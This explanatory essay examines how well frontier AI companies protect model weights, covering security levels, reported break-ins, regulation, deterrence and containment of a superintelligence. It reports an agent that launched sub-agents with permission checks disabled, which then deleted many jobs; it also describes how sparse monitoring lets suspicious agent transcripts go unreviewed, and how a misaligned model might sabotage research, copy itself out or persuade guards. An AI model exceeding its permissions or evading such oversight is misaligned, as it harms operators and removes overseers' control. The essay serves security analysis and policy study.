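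*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony given to a committee of the US Congress in June 2026, describes three main uses of AI for defence. Models can look for flaws, then write and test the repairs. They can read security alerts, which are often too numerous for staff to get through, and pick out the serious ones. They can also help programmers write safer code and translate old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a stake in the question, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. But the first use has visible results. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

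Fixing flaws one at a time leaves an unknown number behind, but formal verification can rule out a whole class of them. The obstacle has been the labour of writing the proofs, much of which AI can now do. A small, simple program can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to check the specification, because a model could easily produce a flawless proof of the wrong property.

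### Who gains more, and for how long

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that current models can find, and each search has an 80% chance of finding each flaw. If an attacker searches first, they find about 80. If the maker searches first and fixes everything it finds, about 20 remain, and the attacker finds about 16. A second search by the maker cuts that to about three. Searching first is therefore a large advantage, and the maker is well placed to do it because it has the source code and can search before release. But a stronger model may later find flaws that neither side could find before, and then it matters again who searches first.

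Part of states' advantage in this race comes from reserves of zero-days, which can stay secret for years. If makers' models find the same flaws within months, states will have to keep replacing their reserves and might lose some of that advantage.

Defenders also have to install each repair, and attackers currently gain more than defenders at this stage. RAND's lowest security level allows about two weeks for updates, which is enough time for more than 20 consecutive GPT-6.2 Astra runs of median length. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues, according to Martin, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose agent crashes a machine loses only a few hours, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems unsupervised could lose patients' records, so it has to test every change.

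Events since the summer support Chismon. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This is poor evidence about attacks on a frontier AI company, which should have fixed such weaknesses long ago, but it shows that attackers adopted the tools within months.

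Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model first, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak do. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, reporting on AISI's tests, puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at about four months. It adds that this figure predates the large gains of April 2026, which open models may or may not match as quickly. Four months is enough time to repair a well-maintained program, but far too little to replace a water company's old equipment or redesign a data centre.

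A frontier AI company is better placed than most defenders because it has the strongest models before anybody else, engineers who can act on what those models find, and control over much of its own software. It can also keep the part of the system that can access the weights small enough to verify. However, its most serious opponents may not have to wait four months for a comparable model, because a rival government could use a strong unreleased model developed at home or a stolen copy of the company's own.

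## How well protected the leading companies are, and what rules require

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not intelligence agencies. Reuters could not independently verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

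Two former White House officials criticised the companies by name. Brianna Rosen, who has studied the security practices of both, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger said the companies spent too little on security given the dangers they describe, and that the government should require them to do more.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outsider could miss a forgotten copy of the weights as easily as a secret control. Neither the reviews nor their dates are public, so nobody else can tell which SL3 measures are missing.

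### What Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic's own description of its security is close to the disputed rating. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the weight security appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Their scope does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop either group.

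Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, shortly before it activated the new protections for Claude Opus 4. Its policy defines these insiders broadly, as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 includes defences against insiders, so Anthropic does not claim to meet all of SL3, whatever RAND's assessors found. Anthropic still has some defences against sophisticated insiders, such as requiring a second person's approval.

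The August report lists ten controls:

| Control | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights over the network |
| Two people to approve access to the weights | Theft by one employee acting alone |
| A list of programs allowed to run | Running malicious software |
| Hardware security keys | Phishing for login details |
| Approval of each device | Logging in from a thief's computer |
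| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Moving a copy somewhere less secure |
| Hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen session for long |
| Separate network segments | Spreading from one system to another |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Going unnoticed |
| Refusing sensitive operations from unapproved networks | Using a stolen administrator account from outside |

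Most of these controls would fit RAND's SL2 or SL3. The list does not include isolated networks or confidential computing, two of the measures RAND relies on at the higher levels, though Anthropic may use controls it did not list.

Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect because it is adding computing capacity from several providers, whose security varies, and because the models are improving faster than its defences.

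### Agents that nobody was watching

Companies now have to watch AI agents working on their internal systems as well as employees. Anthropic uses other models to review some of this work afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, these models check a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, a model would have to produce about 350 suspicious transcripts before there was a 50% chance that the sample included one. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

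In another incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody was logging the employee's use of AI.

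Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters. A disloyal employee could exploit the same gap deliberately.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic sets out its protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. A company should update its policy as it learns, but customers and governments cannot rely on a promise that the company can rewrite a few weeks later.

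Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from earlier in the year, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The recommendations for the industry include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Separating the two is more candid than promising a level the company cannot reach, but it also lets Anthropic stay well below SL4 without breaking its policy.

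The other large American developers have published policies too. Their 2025 versions differed considerably in what they said about weights:

| Developer | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | About SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or hacking, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Stronger security for models with "High" capability; no further development at "Critical" until it has set a suitable standard |
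| xAI (August 2025) | Enough security to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state |
| Meta (February 2025) | Protection against theft and a small research team for high-risk models; a halt to development if the risk is critical |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's levels. None of the four companies promised SL5. Since its September pause, OpenAI has added containment rules and reviews that deal mainly with the risk of its own models escaping.

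Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their main models, so their security matters mostly before release and for any models they keep private.

Companies are also hiring people who know how states attack. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes recruitment by OpenAI and Anthropic, including a reported hire from the CIA. This is a step towards RAND's SL4, which requires such experience, but rebuilding the systems those people have to defend will take much longer.

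### Do cloud companies count as insiders?

Anthropic keeps copies of its weights in other companies' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights can be no more secure than those companies. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage. The article argues that this includes espionage by a cloud company that hosts the weights, and that Anthropic is unlikely to be able to withstand it.

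In the discussion that followed, someone replied that very few people at the partner companies are authorised to use the weights. The critics answered that authorisation was irrelevant, because a thief only needs physical or digital access to the machines.

The disagreement partly depends on who qualifies as a sophisticated insider under the policy. If the term covers everyone at a cloud company who can access the machines, Anthropic has probably kept its promise, but only because the promise doesn't cover threats from this large group. If it doesn't, Anthropic has to protect the weights from these people. Confidential computing would help in either case.

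### How Hacktron got into OpenAI's code

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe how they did it:

1. OpenAI's public help forum ran on Discourse, a program made by another company. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect a component that Discourse used to read images, and it found that some security fixes were missing. By uploading a specially made image, they could run their own code on the forum's server.
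2. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A flaw in OpenAI's login system allowed whoever controlled the forum to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in.
3. Some of those people were OpenAI employees. Their accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which had a connection to the company's private code.
4. The researchers used an employee's Codex to submit a proposed change to OpenAI's main internal code repository. They then stopped testing.

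The researchers say they chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive, and they do not claim to have reached model weights. A proposed change does nothing until someone accepts it, so a second reviewer could have stopped an attempt to tamper with the code. But review does not stop an intruder from reading the code, which may contain valuable training methods. The researchers think they could also have reached employees' email and Slack messages where staff had connected them.

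OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid a $6,500 bounty. It said its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing the forum and the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. The exclusion makes sense because the forum ran on another company's servers, which OpenAI could not give permission to attack. But the forum was the entry point, and a spy would attack it without permission.

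### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

In October, Cathedral, a security start-up, revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* article, reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

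Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had obtained a limited amount of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said the intruders had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the break-in meant for national security.

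Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about whether the test was legitimate. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Neither break-in shows that the weights were easy to steal. Both companies may protect them much better than a help forum or a sales program, which would be a sensible use of a limited budget. But a spy could use salaries and private messages to choose whom to bribe, and source code to look for more flaws. Both groups of researchers reported what they had found, whereas a state would have kept quiet and tried to stay inside for months, as the SolarWinds hackers did.

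Both attacks started with outside software. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, told the *Post* that connecting such software to company systems was a huge problem for everyone. A company can isolate its model weights from this software, but its staff still need email, calendars and a way to pay people.

### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the binding rules. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe if those models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, but the Act itself does not define "adequate".

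A code of practice gives more detail, and companies may sign it to help show that they comply. A developer has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for states, and then choose measures to match. METR (2025) published an example of the document a company might write, based mainly on the code, with blank sections for the company to complete. The code's flexibility is useful because companies work differently, but it also lets each developer set much of its own target.

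Anthropic signed the code, which requires protections against insiders, but the company excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its protections are meant to stop. A regulator could reasonably ask which insiders they do cover.

The code exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would have little reason to steal such a model. A new open-weight release can therefore remove the obligation to protect an older closed model. The exemption would not apply to a superintelligence far more capable than any other model.

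Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that is enough to affect a security budget.

### California's law and American export controls

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a company can comply more easily by promising less.

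The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and was using it quietly, this part of the law would not require the company to tell anyone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

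Export controls restrict who may send a technology abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A licence requirement mostly affects companies that obey the law. It might persuade a developer not to keep copies in a risky country, but it would not stop someone willing to steal the weights.

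In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government can therefore act quickly when it is worried about a model. But the dispute was about what users could get the model to do, and the models' return did not depend on any public test of how well Anthropic guarded the weights.

Both companies have asked for more regulation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require developers, and the companies that run their models, to secure the systems they control. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risks. It acknowledged that transparency alone would not be enough. Requiring developers to secure their systems would go further than requiring them to describe their security, but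 only if someone checked that they complied.

### Why outsiders can verify so little

According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company removes text from the public version if it could make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets. The company shows the removed text to an internal testing team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the removals were justified. This is better than asking the public to trust the company alone, but the company still decides how much the reviewers can see.

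A review of another part of the August report shows how limited that access can be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They call the work "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future. They examined whether models might act against their developer's intentions, not whether anyone could steal the weights.

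An outside reviewer who only reads a company's report cannot find a danger that the company has missed. Anthropic later admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. A reviewer could have checked every claim in that report and still missed the contractors' unfiltered conversations on those platforms, because finding them would have required examining the systems.

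Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of the whole report. thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so and recommends that it do so next time.

Government testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. By December, however, the institute had tested two of OpenAI's newest models. But its tests measure what a model can do to someone else's network, so a high score doesn't show that the model's own weights are well protected.

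An independent auditor could inspect a company's systems, hire people to attack them, and publish only the security level reached, the date, and the number of unmet requirements. Customers and governments would learn much more from this than from a company's own list of controls. To make results comparable, auditors would first need a formal standard, and RAND says its security levels are not one. Because the auditor would hold a detailed account of every weakness it found at several frontier companies, it would need security at least as good as theirs.

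## Would the highest security level be enough for a superintelligence?

Even if a company were certified at SL5 on the day it finished training a superintelligence, the certificate would not guarantee that the company could keep it secure. RAND requires only a plausible claim that the security system would stop most top-priority operations by the leading states, and it based its description of those operations on what states could do in 2024.

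### What SL5 leaves out

RAND's strongest grade of attacker has 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. At the cost AISI measured on its hardest cyber range, $1 billion would pay to run about 10,000 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra for a year. Copies of one model would often find the same flaws, so they would achieve less than 10,000 different experts. But by the time a superintelligence exists, a rival state will probably have something much stronger than Astra. If its leaders think the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, they have little reason to limit their spending to $1 billion.

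The word "most" also leaves room for failure. If an SL5 system stopped 90% of top-priority operations, and five states each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%.

RAND also assumed that the attackers were people. Thiergart and colleagues add the possibility that the model itself is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. They call this "a distinct form of insider threat", in which a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger, but their first draft contains no measures designed for it. The draft lets a company follow one set of building rules if it worries only about stolen weights and keys, and another if it also worries about sabotage and models acting on their own.

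Physical measures such as a cap on outgoing data overlap in this way, but measures for staff overlap much less. Background checks look for debts, foreign contacts and divided loyalties, and a persuasive model might win over someone who has none of these.

### Security first, with government help

Many people who expect superintelligence soon argue that security must be in place before it arrives, and that companies cannot provide that security alone. They worry most about a theft late in the race. A rival that copied a model able to do AI research could start using it immediately, and the developer would lose the time it had hoped to spend making the next model safe.

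*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez that security experts at the major companies assume the same and think China could take anything it really wanted. They also told him that security measures that might work would slow the companies down relative to their competitors. An intruder who reads a company's messages may still be unable to copy its weights, so neither statement shows that anyone has stolen a model, though the second comes from people who know the systems.

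Jeffrey Ladish was more hopeful about the engineering in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. He guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3, close to where the *Financial Times*' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic almost three years later. He thought SL5 might take five years and a third of a company's budget. A third of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure alone would be about $13 billion a year.

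Ladish nevertheless called this one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it needs no new fundamental science. Engineers already know how to build secure hardware and write secure code, and have to apply that knowledge to a very complicated system. This argument is plausible for theft but less so for tampering, since nobody yet has a reliable way to screen outside training data.

Like Nevo, he doubts that companies will pay for such security voluntarily. He therefore wants a partnership in which the government contributes vetting, armed guards and hackers, while the companies contribute engineers and knowledge of AI. He would not hand the whole job to the government, which has often failed to protect its own secrets.

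Two of his examples suggest that government help may not be enough. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans, partly by attacking less secure contractors. Chinese hackers also took 22 million personnel records from the government's Office of Personnel Management. The CIA kept its staff's records elsewhere, but Chinese officials could still identify officers posing as diplomats by looking for diplomats whose names were missing from the stolen files.

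### Can anyone keep a working model from a state?

Some security practitioners think nobody can protect a file in regular use from a state that makes stealing it a top priority, so the only reliable protection is not to create it. They also expect companies to reject the most disruptive security measures, use weaker ones and call them equivalent.

Suppose SL5 meant an 80% chance of keeping the weights safe for two years against a top-priority attack. The chance of failure could then be no more than about 0.9% a month. Even if the defence stayed that good and the attackers never improved, it would have only a 33% chance of lasting ten years. The sceptics are probably right that SL5 couldn't keep the weights secret permanently, but that doesn't make two years of secrecy worthless.

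The record of breaches is also a biased sample. It includes personnel files and aircraft plans that thousands of officials and contractors needed to read, whereas hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights. It leaves out the secrets that spies tried and failed to steal, but also the thefts that nobody noticed.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also consider "superpower-proof" security implausible, mostly because of its effect on the workforce. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these researchers would send their skills abroad, and the rest would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks et al. would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is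 roughly SL3.

They argue that a public leak of model weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than theft by a superpower, because terrorists are more likely to use such weapons. This underrates the risk from the superpower, because others can then steal the model from it. Ladish adds that a government willing to steal a model under pressure is unlikely to be careful with it, so the original developer's safety plans may no longer matter.

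### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers can restrain one another even if they cannot keep AI secrets from one another. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have reason to interfere, because the rival might use the system against it or lose control of it. If each side knows that the other will sabotage a rush to build superintelligence, neither has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers are already in this situation, with or without an agreement.

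Each step of sabotage is more serious than the last. The right-hand column compares the steps with the measures that RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose:

| Step | Example | Would SL5 security hinder it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading researchers' messages | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down cooling or a nearby power station | Partly, since the site may depend on outside power |
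| Physical attack | Striking the data centre | Hardly |
| Wider conflict | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | No |

SL5 would thus block the mildest steps but not the most violent ones. This is why deterrence by sabotage requires projects to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) warns that a secretive and heavily fortified race would invite panic.

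Inspections could make up for some of the lost visibility. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival kept to the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. The rival would have to let another party's software into its most secure building, or trust software that both sides had examined.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against conditions for successful deterrence, such as a forbidden act that rivals can detect. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as that act. But automation may increase gradually, with no obvious moment when it becomes complete, and a foreign government would have to detect its completion from outside. States could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but they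 would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

The essay also argues that sabotage usually delays a project without stopping it. Developers can return to a saved checkpoint. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the author had seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them. A few games are weak evidence. Still, a state that believes its survival is at stake may well accept a delay rather than give up the project. The other side would then have to threaten something worse, which makes war more likely.

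According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Wildeford states his conclusion in his title, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one, though they expect this to take months or years, long enough for a rival to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold is.

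AI's effect on hacking also weakens MAIM, which requires projects to be secure against criminals and terrorists but open to sabotage by superpowers. Cheap AI agents are already narrowing the gap between these attackers by giving small groups skills that used to require a large team. A project that a superpower's hackers can easily enter may soon be open to criminals as well.

### Waiting until security is ready

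Another way to avoid losing a superintelligence is to delay building one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research until AI development can continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The researchers are concerned about theft and misuse, but they also fear that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction.

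Some people inside the companies want a slower race too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That is a much weaker request than a halt, since a government could build the tools and never use them.

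Hendrycks and colleagues object that armies want the very abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that the two sides do not trust each other, which is why verification is central to their plan. *Refining MAIM* suggests setting the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because large factories and buildings are easier to watch than research. This earlier threshold would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

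Security would still be necessary if countries agreed to halt AI development. The strongest existing models would remain worth stealing, and a country outside the agreement could use them to continue development. But a halt would give engineers time to finish secure buildings and chips, which they don't have in a race.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

Security measures that keep out spies also keep out journalists, independent researchers and most of the public. If a small group of people with security clearance controls a superintelligence, few others can find out what they use it for or stop them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of an extreme concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries and keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties.

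A model is easier to steal when more organisations hold copies. If ten organisations each had a 5% chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40%. Ladish favours centralisation for this reason, though he is "quite worried" about a government monopoly. The choice depends on whether a person is more afraid of theft or of abuse by the owner, and better engineering cannot settle that. A country with trustworthy courts and elections might reasonably accept more centralisation than one without them.

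Hendrycks and colleagues raise a more immediate objection to a single national project, which is that rivals could see its vast desert compound from space and might attack it before the project succeeded.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. An outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission, and at an isolated site there might be no such outsider. Advocates of strong security can answer that weights and training methods need to be secret, but test results, safety rules and the names of those in charge do not. This is a good answer if inspectors with security clearances who do not work for the project can enter the site and report to a legislature, but not if the people running the project decide what the inspectors see.

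### How long the weights must stay secret

In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, and their project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's results had to stay secret only until the end of the war.

A superintelligence might need similarly brief protection if its developer could use a short lead to strengthen defences everywhere, and SL5 might then be adequate. SL5 would almost certainly be inadequate if the main danger were that the superintelligence could help someone design a weapon, because a stolen copy would stay dangerous and protection would have to last much longer.

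The value of a short lead also depends on computing power. Suppose a developer needs eight months to get from an automated AI researcher to a superintelligence. A thief who steals the automated researcher on the first day but has a quarter as many chips would need 32 months if speed depends entirely on computing power. If speed depends mostly on the quality of the automated researcher's ideas, the thief could almost keep up. Companies could measure how much computing power matters now by giving the same automated researchers different amounts of it and comparing how fast they improve a small model.

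### How much security slows the work

Nobody has measured how much time researchers would lose at an SL5 site, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about the cost of the strictest measures.

Security can cost a company its lead if it slows the work too much. Suppose a company is two years from superintelligence and its rival is three years away. If security makes the work 10% slower, the company needs almost 27 months and keeps more than nine months of its 12-month lead. If theft would wipe out the whole lead, and security would prevent it, then security increases the company's expected lead whenever the risk of theft is above about 22%. If security makes the work a third slower, the company needs 36 months, the same as its rival, and loses its entire lead even if nothing is stolen.

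A company could measure how much SL5 rules slow research by giving two similar teams the same tasks for six months, with only one team working under the rules. Security would slow the work less as AI does more of the research, because AI researchers can work inside a shielded building all the time, while human researchers need travel, phones and weekends away. But the site would then be full of the systems that it might have to contain.

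### Isolation from a system nobody can outthink

Hendrycks and colleagues write that an AI produced by runaway self-improvement might be as hard for people to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds. A locked steel door holds an adult as well as a child, so containment in this comparison depends on whether the adult can persuade a child to open the door.

A site that releases one megabyte a day would need more than 2,700 years to leak a terabyte of weights, or about 170 years if the file were compressed 16-fold. Even a superintelligent model cannot send more data than the hardware can carry. But one megabyte is enough for a malicious program, a flawed design for a chip factory or a very convincing letter. Isolation can therefore stop the weights from leaking without stopping the model from influencing the outside world. People built the model to use its answers, and they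 may not be able to tell which answers are dangerous.

They could accept only answers that a simple program can check, such as mathematical proofs. This would be much safer, but it would rule out most medical, political and business advice.

Researchers can gather evidence by having weaker models and ordinary staff guard stronger models, then measuring how often the guards fail as the ability gap grows. A steep rise in failures would be a strong argument against relying on isolation, but even if failures stayed rare, the result would not cover a gap wider than any tested. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of self-improvement without risking disaster, so experiments are unlikely to settle this question before somebody has to decide whether to rely on isolation.

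### Whether security can be ready in time

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 security in 2028 or 2029, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if both dates hold, the security could arrive a year after the automated researchers, or later if chip makers are slow to add the features it needs.

A company would need up to six months to switch to SL5, so somebody has to foresee a dangerous model up to six months before it exists. *Refining MAIM* notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and that further training and better tools can make a finished model more capable than its early tests suggested. A company that waited for a clear warning would probably start too late.

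The quarterly test attacks by government agencies that Nevo proposes would be the best evidence of readiness, but that evidence would build up slowly. A site that survived two years of tests would have stopped eight attacks in a row, but a site that attackers could beat 31% of the time would still do that about once in 20 tries. To show with the same confidence that attackers succeed less than 5% of the time, the site would have to survive 59 attacks, which would take nearly 15 years at that pace. Testers could work faster, especially with AI agents, but a rival state might still have a method that none of them knew.
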